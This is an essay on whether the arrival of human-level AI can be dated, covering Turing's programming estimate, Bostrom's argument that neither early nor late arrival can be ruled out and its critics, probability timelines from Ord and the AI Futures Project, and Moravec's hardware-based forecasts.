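# Can the arrival of human-level AI be dated? The software problem and uncertainty in both directions

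## What the software problem is and what a forecast of its solution says

Human-level AI is artificial intelligence that can do nearly all the intellectual work people can do, at least as well as they do. Researchers have been guessing when it will arrive since the early days of electronic computers, and they still disagree by decades. Much of the disagreement is about the software problem, which is how to find the programs or learning methods that would let a machine with enough computing power think as well as a person. Computing power can be counted in units but the software problem can't, so even someone who knows a great deal about computers can have little idea when human-level AI will arrive.

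### Turing's sixty workers

Alan Turing (1950) proposed the imitation game, in which an interrogator exchanges written messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. He expected machines to play it well by about the end of the century and thought the obstacle was mainly programming. Estimates of the brain's storage ran from 10¹⁰ to 10¹⁵ bits. Turing favoured the lower values and thought most of the storage was used for visual impressions. He said he would be surprised if the game took more than 10⁹ bits, half his figure for the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, at least against a blind opponent. A store of 10⁷ bits was already practicable. He thought machines probably didn't need to be faster, since parts of the machines of 1950 already worked about a thousand times faster than nerve cells.

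Turing then estimated how many people the programming would need. He produced about a thousand digits of programme a day himself, so he reckoned that about sixty workers, "working steadily through the fifty years", might do the job. The fifty years were the time until the deadline he had already set, and he calculated the number of workers needed to meet it, rather than forecasting how long the software would take.

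Sixty workers writing 1,000 digits a day, 365 days a year for fifty years, would produce about 1.1 × 10⁹ digits, close to the storage he thought the game required. So he seems to have assumed that people would fill the whole store by hand. With weekends and holidays off (250 working days a year), the job would need eighty workers. The condition at the end of his sentence, "if nothing went into the wastepaper basket", matters much more. It excludes every false start, and with it the chance that the workers would not know what to write. His estimate therefore covers only the time needed to write a programme whose contents somebody has already worked out.

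Turing instead suggested building a machine that simulates a child's mind, with little mechanism and "lots of blank sheets", and then educating it. An experimenter would try one child machine, see how well it learned, change it and try again. He compared this to evolution but hoped it would be faster, because an experimenter who can trace the cause of a weakness can probably think of a change that will cure it. He estimated that educating the machine would take about as much work as educating a human child. He did not estimate how many child machines an experimenter would have to try before finding a good one, so he had no way to say how long the search would last.

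### Hardware, software and input/output

Half a century later, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2000), in *When Machines Outsmart Humans*, divided the requirements for an effective artificial intelligence into hardware, software and input/output, the devices that let a computer take in information and act on the world. He called input/output trivial because cameras, speakers and robotic arms already existed. A machine may not need even those for purely intellectual work. Turing had cited Helen Keller, who could neither see nor hear, to show that a pupil can be educated as long as pupil and teacher have some way to communicate with each other.

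Hardware is harder to supply, but its arrival follows from a short formula:

years to wait = doubling time × log₂(power needed ÷ power available)

Bostrom estimated the brain's processing power at between 100 million and 100 billion MIPS (millions of instructions per second). IBM expected to have a supercomputer of about a billion MIPS around 2005. Reaching the upper estimate from there would take a hundredfold increase, or between six and seven doublings. At two years per doubling, that is a little over thirteen years, so Bostrom said the best supercomputer would reach the upper estimate before 2019. Any of these inputs could be wrong, and the brain estimates alone differ by a factor of a thousand. But a thousandfold error would shift the date by only about twenty years, the time ten doublings take, so even a bad guess about the brain gives a usable answer as long as the doubling continues.

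The formula can't be applied to software because nobody knows how much is needed, and it is not clear what to measure. The number of digits in a program is not a suitable measure, because a short program may be right and a very long one useless.

People close to the subject have repeatedly named software as the obstacle. McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) wrote in *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* that existing computers might be too slow and small to simulate many higher functions of the brain, but that the major obstacle was "our inability to write programs taking full advantage of what we have". The philosopher David Chalmers (2010) also argued in *The Singularity* that the bottleneck was finding the right algorithms, and that no one had come close. Bostrom, however, thought the machines of the 1960s and 1970s were so weak that no program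 could have succeeded on them. If he was right, the early failures are weaker evidence of how hard the software is than they seem, because even a good idea would have failed on those machines.

### Software that nobody writes

Today's AI resembles Turing's child machine far more than a program written by his sixty workers. People write a fairly short program that sets up a neural network, which is a huge formula containing billions of adjustable numbers, and a rule for adjusting them. At the start the numbers are random and the output is noise. During training the computer runs an example through the network, such as a passage of text with the next word hidden, compares the output with the right answer, and shifts each number slightly in the direction that reduces the error. It repeats this an enormous number of times. The trained network can translate, write code or answer questions, though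 no person wrote any of its numbers. Turing foresaw that the machine's teacher would often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside".

This makes hardware and software harder to separate. A faster computer would not have helped people write the programme by hand, but with training, the same learning method usually produces better software when it has more computing power and data, even if nobody has had a new idea. AlphaZero, a game-playing system from Google DeepMind, started with only the rules of chess and learned by playing against itself. After four hours of training, it had overtaken Stockfish, a leading chess program into which people had put a great deal of chess knowledge.

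Forecasters therefore often merge the two. Effective compute is computing power multiplied by the gain from better algorithms, so four times the computing power, used three times as efficiently, counts as twelve times the effective compute. The AI Futures Project, a research group that publishes regular AI forecasts, ties this to a general index of capability:

capability index = a + b × log(computing power × algorithmic gain)

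The group sets the two constants, a and b, to match the index's current level (161 in its mid-2026 update) and growth (15 points a year). On this scale, a tenfold increase in computing power counts exactly as much as algorithms that use computing power ten times as efficiently.

That supplies something like the missing unit, but not how much of it is needed. One of the AI Futures Project's milestones is the point at which a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The project had relied on the length of task that AI can complete, but it concluded that no one knows which length would correspond to this milestone, or even whether any finite length would. It also called the idea that one number for training compute determines capability "increasingly fraught". Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), at the research organisation RAND, likewise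 warn in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* that the level of inputs does not uniquely determine what a system can do.

One reason is that training needs feedback on whether an attempt worked. Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford, attributes the recent leaps in mathematics and coding to the fact that a model in those fields can repeatedly attempt a problem, check the answer and strengthen whatever worked (80,000 Hours, 2026, *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*). A system learning to run a profitable café in the same way would first have to run 100,000 unprofitable ones. For work like this, the software problem is still to find a learning method that nobody has yet. The more intellectual work is like this, the less a hardware forecast can stand in for a software forecast, and people who agree about the hardware disagree about how much of it is.

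Even Turing's assumption of a fixed daily output no longer holds, because the pace of work on the software now depends partly on how good the software already is. Estimates of the speed-up vary. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project estimated in mid-2026 that AI made software engineers at AI companies about twice as fast. Anthropic's staff had put their own speed-up at about fourfold in an April survey, while a study by the evaluation group METR found a factor of only 1.04 to 1.2, which METR itself considered too low.

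### How to read a timeline

A forecaster who cannot calculate a date can still state how likely arrival is by each year. A timeline, properly understood, is that whole spread of probability. Suppose someone writing at the end of 2026 gives these figures, invented for illustration:

| By the end of | Chance that human-level AI has arrived |
|---|---|
| 2029 | 10% |
| 2031 | 25% |
| 2035 | 50% |
| 2050 | 75% |
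| 2090 | 90% |

The forecast's median is 2035, meaning that human-level AI is 50% likely to arrive by then. The 80% interval runs from 2029, by which arrival is 10% likely, to 2090, by which it is 90% likely. The remaining 10% includes the possibility that human-level AI never arrives. The interval starts six years before the median and ends 55 years after it, so the distribution has a long right tail.

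A single number from the table can mislead. The most likely arrival years are 2030 and 2031, at 7.5% each, yet the same forecaster gives a 75% chance that human-level AI will still not exist at the end of 2031. If it doesn't, the forecaster removes the 25% assigned to the years that have passed and rescales the rest. The new median is the year when the original table reached a cumulative 62.5%, about 2042. That is seven years later than the original median, although the forecaster has learned only that the first five years passed without an arrival.

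Toby Ord's *Broad Timelines*, published by Forethought in March 2026, describes Kokotajlo's forecast for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, a higher bar than human-level AI. The most likely year was 2028, but Kokotajlo gave only a 27% chance of arrival by then. His median was 2030, and his 80% interval ran from 2027 to some point after 2050. Kokotajlo is known for short timelines. "Four years" would fairly describe his median, but Ord thinks most listeners would take it to mean between three and five.

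The tail extends toward later dates partly because arrival cannot come earlier than today and has no latest date. The AI Futures Project adds that in futures where AI comes late, computing power and the research workforce are also growing more slowly, so the same remaining progress takes more years. Forecasters also lengthen the tail on purpose, to allow for mistakes in their models. Brendan Halstead, another member of the group, had a model that gave a 70% chance of reaching the coding milestone by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. He lowered these to 60% and 80%, partly to account for "unknown unknowns". His figures, like his colleagues', assume that work goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it down.

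Groups of forecasters show a similar skew. In a survey by Müller and Bostrom (2016), *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, respondents gave the years by which they thought machines would be 10%, 50% and 90% likely to be able to do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The median answers were 2022, 2040 and 2075. The mean answer for 50% was 2081, forty-one years later than the median, because the form accepted any year up to 5000 and some very late answers raised the mean.

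Medians can also change quickly. Kokotajlo's median for the coding milestone went from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

### Unknown, far off, or beyond estimating

People who say that nobody knows when human-level AI will come may mean one of three things. They may mean that the probability is spread over a wide range of dates, and nearly every serious forecaster agrees with that. They may mean that the date is probably far off, which is a forecast and needs evidence just as "within five years" does. Or they may mean that the date cannot be estimated at all, because nothing available justifies one spread of probability over another.

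Chalmers shows that someone can hold the first of these attitudes without the last. He thought that the algorithms had not been discovered and that hardware trends were a poor guide. Yet he wrote in 2010 that he would be surprised by human-level AI within three decades, and he put the probability of its arrival before 2100 at somewhat over one-half. Anyone who thinks the date can't be estimated has to say that he was not justified in giving these estimates.

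The most common mistake is to treat an unknown date as a distant one. Ord compares this to a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't. Bostrom argued against confident sceptics in his essay that no one can consistently hold both that the date is beyond estimating and that it is certainly distant. Declining to name a year is a much weaker position than either. Sarma and colleagues offer no definitive timeline because they think such precision would mislead, but they do compare the ranges that surveys, prediction markets and computing-power models produce.

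Uncertainty is deep when people do not know, or cannot agree on, the right model or the probabilities. For example, people face deep uncertainty when several competent forecasters use rival models and there is no accepted way to choose between them. A single forecaster whose estimate has a wide but definite spread is uncertain only in the ordinary sense.

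## The view that the date cannot be known and that neither side may be confident

Bostrom thought that nobody could work out rigorously how long the software problem would take to solve, and that this counted as much against confidence in a very long wait as against confidence in a short one. He conceded to the sceptics that half a century after the first computers there was still nothing resembling an intelligent machine, that researchers had repeatedly broken their promises, and that the problem might be too hard for human brains ever to solve.

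He didn't think the broken promises proved much, because he blamed them on weak machines. Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, had already quoted the roboticist Hans Moravec's explanation that the machines stayed weak for so long because budgets for AI research fell about as fast as computers became cheaper. Researchers went from $10 million supercomputers in the mid-1960s to $10,000 workstations in the late 1980s, but their machines stayed at about 1 MIPS, which Moravec compared to the power of an insect's brain.

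### The argument in steps

Bostrom did not number his premises, but the argument of the essay runs roughly like this:

1. Human-level AI needs hardware, software and input/output.
2. The input/output devices already exist, and hardware to match the brain will almost certainly exist well before 2050.
3. The software problem is soluble in principle, because humans already have human-level intelligence.
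4. Researchers can describe two ways of getting the software, and there may be faster ways that nobody has thought of.
5. Nobody can rigorously analyse how long the software will take, and this holds equally for people who feel confident that it will take an extremely long time.
6. In the absence of evidence, nobody should rule out either an early arrival or a very late one.
7. Therefore people should take seriously the possibility of human-level AI within fifty years, and nobody has grounds for dismissing it.

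People often infer from the uncertainty about the date that human-level AI is far off, but a sceptic who does so has no better analysis behind him than the enthusiast has. In a parenthesis in the essay, he wrote that to assume that AI is impossible or will take thousands of years is "at least as unwarranted as to make the opposite assumption". Anyone who describes the world of 2050 and leaves out human-level AI is making a big assumption that could well be false.

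He did not say what the opposite assumption is. It might be that human-level AI will certainly come soon, or only that it will come at some point. The first reading fits the parenthesis better, since it contrasts two confident forecasts.

The conclusion is modest, perhaps more modest than Bostrom wanted. When he answered his critics in 2003, he restated it as the claim that we should assign "substantial probability" to machines outsmarting humans within fifty years. Ignorance alone doesn't justify that claim, because someone who can't rule an event out may still give it a 1% chance. Bostrom needed positive reasons to think the software was within reach, so his claim depends heavily on his proof that a solution exists and on his two routes to it.

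### The proof of possibility and the two routes

Human brains are physical objects that think at a human level, which proves that at least one arrangement of matter can do what a human-level AI would have to do, while no such proof exists for faster-than-light travel.

The human brain proves that a physical object can think, but Bostrom needed a digital computer to do it. Stuart Hameroff and Roger Penrose had suggested that the brain exploits delicate quantum states inside its cells, which an ordinary computer might be unable to reproduce in any reasonable time. Bostrom called this implausible in 1998 and assumed it was false. As he admitted, the brain's existence also doesn't show that people are clever enough to find the software. Nor does it help to date the software's arrival. Evolution took hundreds of millions of years to get from the first nervous systems to the human brain, and engineers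 might be far quicker, but the proof doesn't show by how much.

One route to the software was to copy the brain's methods. Neuroscientists would learn how nerve cells are initially wired and how experience strengthens and weakens the connections between them. Programmers would reproduce both in a computer, and the result would be something like a toddler, which people would then have to educate. By 2000 researchers had built a silicon retina and a silicon cochlea, and had reasonably good models of the primary visual cortex, where the cortex begins processing what the eyes see, but they were still far from understanding higher-level thinking.

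In 1998, Bostrom explained why he thought the remaining gap might be small. When experimenters rerouted visual signals in newborn ferrets to the part of the brain that normally handles sound, that region became sensitive to visual features. People who have been blind from an early age can use their visual cortex to read Braille. The cortex also looks remarkably similar across regions and even across species. This suggested to him that the brain depends on a few general learning rules, "maybe as few as two or three", rather than on a vast number of inborn special-purpose circuits. He added that humans pulled ahead of other apes too quickly for evolution to have built in much detailed content. The route would have been unexpectedly hard, he wrote, if each mental ability had turned out to depend on its own hopelessly complicated inherited wiring.

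The other route, which he called more like science fiction, was to emulate a particular brain. Tiny machines would take apart a frozen or vitrified brain and record the position of every nerve cell and connection. A computer would then simulate the whole network in detail. This would not require understanding how thinking works, because the simulation would reproduce it. Instead of solving the software problem, researchers would need accurate measurements, enough computing power, and enough neuroscience to know how each type of cell behaves.

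Today's large trained networks came by neither route exactly as Bostrom described it. They learn from experience, as his toddler would have, but nobody took their learning rule from the brain. They use backpropagation, a procedure that works out which way to shift each of a network's adjustable numbers. Bostrom knew about backpropagation in 1998 but doubted it would be enough. He wrote that it worked for networks of up to a few thousand neurons, but that training time tended to rise dramatically with size. It also needed a detailed error signal for every output, and he couldn't see where that would come from outside a few well-defined tasks. He thought methods closer to the brain's might have better prospects. For language models, ordinary text provides the signal, because the model predicts the next word and the text contains the right answer.

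The essay allowed for methods that nobody had yet thought of. But Bostrom had already thought of the method that has since got furthest. He listed its known weaknesses correctly and judged it unlikely to succeed. His failure to recognize the right method supports his claim about software better than anything in the essay itself.

### Ravetz's objection, and the others

The journal *Futures*, which published the essay, also printed five commentaries on it, and Bostrom answered each in *Taking Intelligent Machines Seriously*. Only Ellen Jenkins and Jerry Ravetz disputed the claim about timing. Graham Molitor accepted nearly everything. Rakesh Kapoor objected that human-level AI would be undesirable, and Steve Fuller objected that it would not matter much unless ordinary people around the world could get access to it.

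Ravetz made the most serious objection, writing that dreams of ever-smarter machines are "quickly cured by an acquaintance with the discussions of the malfunctioning of IT systems". Bostrom took him to mean that software on faster computers grows bulkier and buggier until its faults cancel the gains from extra speed. If so, no amount of additional computing power would lead to human-level AI.

Bostrom noticed the same idea in the work of the computer scientist Jaron Lanier. In *One Half a Manifesto*, Lanier (2000) complained that people who predict thinking machines confuse the ideal computers of theory with real ones. Real computers, he argued, break for reasons that people can't always analyse, and they are hard to improve, partly because too much depends on old design decisions for engineers to change them. Somebody would have to write the software for a machine clever enough to design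 its successors, and humans had given "absolutely no evidence of being able to write such software". Lanier also dismissed the idea that computers would somehow become smart on their own.

Ravetz and Lanier gave a reason, drawn from experience with real software, to expect a long delay. Because they were not simply appealing to ignorance, Bostrom had to show that the reason was a bad one. He replied that it worked at best against classical AI, in which people write out the rules of thought by hand, and even there only with qualifications, since classical AI was making some progress. Classical programs are brittle and stop altogether when something is slightly wrong, whereas brains work well even though their parts are unreliable and rather haphazardly organised. Programs that tolerated errors as the brain does might escape what he called "death from complexity", and emulating a scanned brain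 would not depend on hand-written rules either. He did concede that software looked harder than hardware or input/output.

Later events have mostly supported his view. Lanier was right that people couldn't write such software by hand, but they learned to train networks to do a great deal that they couldn't program. These networks can now cope with the kind of complicated programs that worried Ravetz. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Wiblin (2026) reported in July that the best of them often completed software work that would take a person 12 to 24 hours. The part of the objection that still holds is that the networks are unreliable. According to a rule of thumb that Wiblin attributes to METR, a model that succeeds at half of a set of tasks overall will complete about a third of them every time and another third never.

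Jenkins thought Bostrom had mistaken progress towards AI's immediate, practical goals for progress towards autonomous thinking beings. Bostrom agreed that nearly all AI research had modest aims, but said his argument didn't depend on its having more ambitious ones. That is fair, since he was counting on neuroscientists more than on AI researchers. Jenkins's objection has more force against people who now extrapolate from AI's performance on practical tasks. She also pointed out that many AI researchers doubted that fully autonomous, conscious AI was possible. Bostrom, who had made no claim about consciousness, answered that many others thought it was.

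Fuller doubted that machines relying on familiar human methods would solve new problems. Bostrom replied that a machine built on the brain's principles would be at least as good at new problems as people. His reply applies only to machines built by the routes he described. People have built a different kind, so Fuller's doubt is harder to answer now than it was in 2003.

### Did Bostrom contradict himself?

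In the abstract of his 1998 paper, Bostrom said he would outline "the case for believing" that superhuman AI would arrive within the first third of the 21st century, or by about 2033. By superintelligence he meant an intellect that far outdoes the cleverest people at almost everything, from original science to social skills. This is a much more demanding standard than human-level AI, yet he expected it to be met sooner than the fifty years given in the later essay. He expected the hardware within the first quarter of the century and thought neuroscientists might know enough about the brain's basic principles by 2012. He also expected human-level AI to help build better AI, so that superintelligence would soon follow.

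He gives a year for the arrival of human-level AI, which seems to contradict the claim that nobody can date it because nobody can rigorously analyse the software problem.

In his 1998 paper, Nick Bostrom said that the time needed for the neuroscience was difficult to estimate, and he called his figure of fifteen years "a wild guess". In a postscript of March 2008, he wrote that he had chosen the word "case" deliberately and had not meant to deny that somebody could also outline a case against. All things considered, he gave superintelligence by 2033 a probability of less than 50%. He thought there was great uncertainty about whether and when it would happen, and that people should take seriously the possibility that it would happen by then.

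So the two papers are consistent if the first argues only that 2033 is a serious possibility. A reader in 1998 could hardly have known that, because without the postscript written ten years later, the abstract reads like an endorsement. The conclusion adds that if there is a way to guarantee that superintelligences never harm people, "then such intellects will be created". The papers differ mostly in how firmly Bostrom wrote, and the essay is the better guide to what he could defend. The wild guess did badly, since in 2013 researchers were still listing a breakthrough in understanding the brain's algorithms among the things that might one day speed AI up.

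In *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, Bostrom (2014) wrote that people would very likely develop human-level machine intelligence if science and technology kept progressing, but that it was difficult to predict how long this would take. It is coherent to be nearly sure that something will happen while having little idea when. In the Oxford Martin School's *Nick Bostrom on artificial intelligence*, he answered a question about the date of superintelligence with "Nobody knows", and recommended thinking about a spread of probability instead of a particular year.

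### Putting numbers on the two-sided view

Bostrom never said how sure a person must be to count as confident. Luke Muehlhauser (2013) did, in *When Will AI Be Created?*, an essay for MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He thought it unreasonable to be 70% confident that AI was less than 30 years away, and equally unreasonable to be 70% confident that it was more than 100 years away:

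P(arrival within 30 years) < 70%

P(arrival after more than 100 years) < 70%

For a forecast made in 2013, this means less than a 70% chance of arrival by 2043 and more than a 30% chance by 2113. Muehlhauser thought the two bounds narrowed his probabilities quite a lot, but they allow more than he suggested. Someone who gave a 69% chance to the first five years would have satisfied both, and so would someone who gave 31% to the decade before 2113 and the other 69% to dates after the year 3000. The medians of those two forecasts are about a thousand years apart. The bounds do exclude near-certainty of an early or a late arrival, including the confident expectation of a wait of thousands of years.

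The lack of a rigorous analysis was not his only reason. Experts tend to forecast badly when they get no feedback on earlier forecasts, and nobody gets feedback on the first arrival of human-level AI. Software progress is also uneven. He listed events that could slow AI down, such as an end to the growth in computing power, the exhaustion of the easy discoveries, social collapse or a reluctance to continue. Other events could speed it up, such as a breakthrough in neuroscience or a "Sputnik moment" that set off a race. Nobody knew which of these would happen or in what order. Companies, at least, have since entered something close to such a race. Wiblin puts the AI industry's capital spending for 2026 at perhaps $600 billion.

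Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares (2025) defend the same view in *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that predicting that a technology is coming can be an easy call even when predicting its date is a hard one. In 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard could warn the American government that nuclear weapons were coming, but he couldn't have added that the first would be ready to test in six years. They insist that someone who doesn't know when AI is coming can't conclude from this that it is a long way off.

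People who hold this view mostly cite forecasts that were too late. In 2021, the community on the forecasting site Metaculus estimated that the first general AI would arrive in 2049. Its estimate moved to 2037 in 2022 and 2033 in 2023. In 1901, Wilbur Wright predicted, in a low mood, that powered flight would take a thousand years. In 1903, the *New York Times* published an article suggesting it would take one to ten million years, and the Wright brothers flew about two months later.

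These cases show that confident forecasts of a long delay can fail badly, even when they come from the person about to succeed. They can't show that forecasts are more often too late than too early, because Yudkowsky and Soares picked them to illustrate surprise at fast progress. Forecasters have also moved their dates later. Daniel Kokotajlo's median for AI able to do 99% of fully remote jobs was once 2027, and Ord notes in his Forethought essay that Kokotajlo has since made it a little later. Yudkowsky and Soares apply their rule to both sides, since they also reject claims to know that smarter-than-human AI is imminent.

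Toby Ord's own forecast for transformative AI has a median of 2038 and an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years away, or roughly 2029 to 2126. He uses the term for AI that could take over the world if its aims were bad and that is doubling the pace of scientific and technological progress, which is again a higher bar than human-level AI. He thinks nearly everyone's forecast should have a spread of about this shape, for two reasons. The first is that very well-informed people disagree by decades. Anyone who settles on a narrow range has to believe that the peers who disagree are almost certainly wrong, though in a dispute between equals the other person is right about half the time. The second is that most of those experts have wide spreads themselves. When the research group Epoch AI collected leading estimates in 2023, every one had an 80% interval at least fifty years wide.

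Disagreement among forecasters supports a wide range of dates only to the extent that they reached their views independently. If they widen their ranges because their colleagues' ranges are wide, the width stops being evidence. Ord's argument also depends on who counts as a peer. A forecaster who has studied the subject for years and can point to a specific mistake in a rival's model doesn't have to give that rival equal weight. But nobody has found a mistake that invalidates all the early forecasts or all the late ones, and until somebody does, a wide range seems right.

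### What follows from not knowing

Bostrom's argument works against anyone who assigns almost no probability to an early arrival, or to a very late one, without evidence. People have drawn two further conclusions from it that don't follow.

Uncertainty about the date does not imply that all dates are equally likely. In his 80,000 Hours interview of July 2026, Ord said that the best short answer to the question of when is "We don't know", and that he could not rule out even nine months. Yet he gives 50% to the twelve years up to 2038, about 4.2% a year, and 40% to the 88 years after that, about 0.45% a year. He thus treats a typical year before 2038 as about nine times as likely as a typical year in the later period. Turning near-total ignorance into probabilities is a separate problem, but nothing in Bostrom's essay requires those probabilities to be equal.

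The other is that nobody may estimate at all. Bostrom said that a *rigorous* analysis was out of reach, but he still offered plausibility arguments and later a probability. Someone who expects a later date can do the same. Suppose someone in 2003 had given human-level AI a 20% chance within fifty years because the brain seemed much harder to understand than Bostrom supposed. That person would have ruled nothing out, so the parenthesis would not have applied to him, and his disagreement with Bostrom would have been about neuroscience.

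Both sides lack a rigorous analysis, but one may still have better evidence than the other. Bostrom applied his rule only "in the absence of evidence". Once somebody produces evidence, as Ravetz tried to, the rule no longer applies and the evidence has to be judged on its merits.

### What would justify confidence

Muehlhauser wrote that confidence in a date would be justified by a measure on which progress is regular enough to extrapolate and some known level reliably means that human-level AI has arrived. Computer chess had such a measure, because the programs' strength rose steadily and everyone knew what level a program had to reach. In 1989 David Levy asked participants in the World Computer Chess Championship when a program would beat the human world champion. Of the 43 who answered, 28 named a year after 1997 and one said never. People who extrapolated the trend in the programs' strength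 predicted almost exactly 1997, the year it happened.

Nobody has a measure like that for human-level AI. The favourite candidate is METR's measure of the length of software task that AI can complete half the time. Wiblin says this length had been doubling about every four months since mid-2024. Ord objects that even if the trend were perfect, nobody knows what length would correspond to human-level AI. The AI Futures Project raised a similar problem with its coding milestone. By July 2026 the measure was also reaching its upper limit, because METR could not design tasks long enough for the best models to fail.

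Brain emulation would meet Muehlhauser's standard better than any other proposed approach. The human brain has about 10¹¹ nerve cells, so researchers who could faithfully emulate a small animal's brain, then a larger one, would know how far they had to go and could measure how fast they were progressing. But Muehlhauser pointed out that by 2013 nobody had emulated even the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has only 302 nerve cells.

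Confidence in a long delay would need different evidence. Showing that faults grow as fast as abilities, in trained networks as well as hand-written programs, would be enough. A proof that no learning method can acquire some necessary skill without decades of real experience might also be enough. Without either, the passage of time still provides some evidence. Ord says that if more computing power hasn't produced extremely powerful AI by the early or mid-2030s, this may be a sign that a conceptual breakthrough is missing.

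Evidence can also settle one end of the range and leave the other open. In 2013 Muehlhauser would have accepted a probability as high as 70% that AI was more than a century away. In 2026 Ord puts that probability at about 10%, for a more demanding kind of AI. He is in effect confident that the wait will not be extremely long, but he still allows for arrival at almost any time before then.

Kokotajlo's probabilities, which Ord breaks down by American presidential term, give a 76% chance of AI as good as top human experts by January 2037, well over Muehlhauser's limit for the next thirty years. Ord still calls this a broad distribution, and it meets his standard because it has a long tail. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, was much more certain in February 2025, when he said that AI equivalent to a country of highly intelligent people would come "almost certainly no later than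 2030". Muehlhauser based his limit on the evidence of 2013, so exceeding it doesn't by itself make either man wrong. But each needs to explain what people have learned since then that bears on the date. Kokotajlo's group bases its explanation on the growth of computing power and the gains from better algorithms.

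## The view that computing power sets the date

Bostrom thought that the hardware could be forecast but not the software. Others have argued that a forecast of the hardware is enough to roughly date human-level AI. In their view, the right programs are hard to find mainly because computers are too weak. Once computing power is cheap enough, researchers can test far more ideas and let machines learn what people would otherwise have to work out and write down.

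### Moravec's case and McCarthy's reply

Hans Moravec (1976), in *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE*, compared AI with flight. Early builders with weak engines had to get the aerodynamics almost perfect, and mostly failed. With enough power even a shingle will fly, and builders can learn from a bad aeroplane how to make a better one. Moravec thought AI researchers were stuck at the weak-engine stage, with about a millionth of the power they needed. In his view, they were looking for methods that used very little computation, without evidence that such methods existed. With more power they could run rival schemes against each other and keep whatever worked. He also noted that octopuses and birds had evolved clever brains separately from mammals, which suggested that intelligence was not so hard to find.

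John McCarthy, Moravec's adviser, doubted this. In *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE"* (1976), he wrote that the ideas of the time might fail even with a billion times the processing power, and that existing computers might succeed if somebody programmed them well enough. But he allowed that the shortest path might include Moravec's millionfold increase.

His best point used Moravec's own estimates, which implied that the laboratory's computer could do everything the human visual system does to a single image in 160,000 seconds, or just under two days. A newer model would need about nine hours. If people had known what program to run, they could have run it slowly and shown that it worked. Nobody had done so, which suggests that they lacked the program as well as the computing power.

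This doesn't fully refute Moravec's argument, because he wanted the extra power partly to help find the program. A researcher who waits two days for each result can test about 180 ideas a year, but on a machine a million times faster, each test would take a sixth of a second.

By 1998 Moravec had some evidence that learning would take over from programming as computers improved. When widely available computers reached 10 MIPS, programs that read printed text still relied on hand-designed detectors for parts of letters. Above 100 MIPS, some programs could learn unusual typefaces from examples, and the best soon learned everything that way. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) expected big computers at the factory to do the training and cheap robots to receive copies of the result. This is close to how companies now produce and distribute AI models.

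The economist Robin Hanson wasn't convinced that the pattern was general. In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998), he noted that many AI researchers had long avoided reading, speech and vision because they thought processing power limited progress there. They had chosen fields where they thought the obstacle was how much knowledge their programs contained, and he saw no particular reason why progress in those fields should keep pace with hardware. He also asked whether, if the power of each researcher's computer set the pace of progress, it would be better to fire most researchers and give the rest supercomputers.

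Moravec answered with a simple model in which the cost of computing halved every year, human-level AI needed 100 million MIPS, and a thousand researchers each started with 100 MIPS. They would succeed in year 20. If their employers fired all but ten and spent the savings on hardware, those ten would have enough computing power by year 14, but Moravec didn't think they could get through enough trial and error by then. Hanson replied that the model was incomplete unless it specified how many trials the job required and how the number of trials depended on people and machines.

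Nobody could say how many trials would be needed, so nobody could say how long the software would take. Moravec got his figure of twenty years by assuming that a thousand people would have finished their trials by the time the hardware arrived.

### The hardware dates

Moravec estimated the brain's power from the retina, whose function he could compare with that of vision programs. The optic nerve has about a million fibres, each reporting an edge or a movement about ten times a second. A program needs about 100 instructions for each report:

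1,000,000 × 10 × 100 = 1 billion instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS

The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gives 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ instructions per second. As a check, he rated Deep Blue, the machine that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, at 3 million MIPS for chess. That is a thirtieth of his figure for the brain, and he thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply about a thirtieth of his brainpower to such an unnatural task.

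In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), Moravec described how his predicted dates had changed. The table compares them with Bostrom's and with one by the inventor Ray Kurzweil.

| Forecast | Brain's power (operations per second) | Machine | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1974 | 10¹² | A million linked chips, built with an Apollo-scale effort | Within about ten years |
| Moravec, mid-1980s | 10¹³ | A $10,000 computer | 2020 to 2030 |
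| Moravec, 1998 | 10¹⁴ | A $1,000 computer | 2020s |
| Bostrom, 1998 | 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁷ | The best supercomputer | 2004 to 2024 |
| Bostrom, 2000 | 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁷ | The best supercomputer | Before 2019 for the upper figure |
| Kurzweil, 2001 | 2 × 10¹⁶ | A $1,000 computer | 2023 |

Moravec's predicted date moved about forty years later. His estimate of the brain's computing power rose a hundredfold, but at one doubling every two years that accounts for only about thirteen years. The rest comes mainly from his changing view of what people would pay. In 1974 he imagined a government project costing a few billion dollars. By 1998 he thought nobody would dedicate a $20 million supercomputer to imitating one person when millions of real people were available, so AI would have to wait for a machine costing about $1,000. How cheap the machine must be depends on how much experimenting researchers need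 to do, so uncertainty about the software also makes the required price uncertain.

Kurzweil extended his curve of computing power for decades past the point where machines match people. Around 2004 Eliezer Yudkowsky asked him why growth would still follow that curve once the chip designers were machines that think thousands of times faster than people. Kurzweil answered that the machines' faster research was what would keep growth on the curve. That answer treats the curve as more basic than the research that produces it, and he gave no reason why the faster research should exactly offset whatever would otherwise slow growth.

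### Was Bostrom's hardware forecast right?

Bostrom's date of just before 2019 depended heavily on its starting point, the billion-MIPS machine that IBM expected to have around 2005. The best supercomputer that actually existed when he wrote ran at about 10 million MIPS. Starting from there, the same two-year doubling gives a date more than eight years later:

2000 + 2 × log₂(100 billion ÷ 10 million) ≈ 2027

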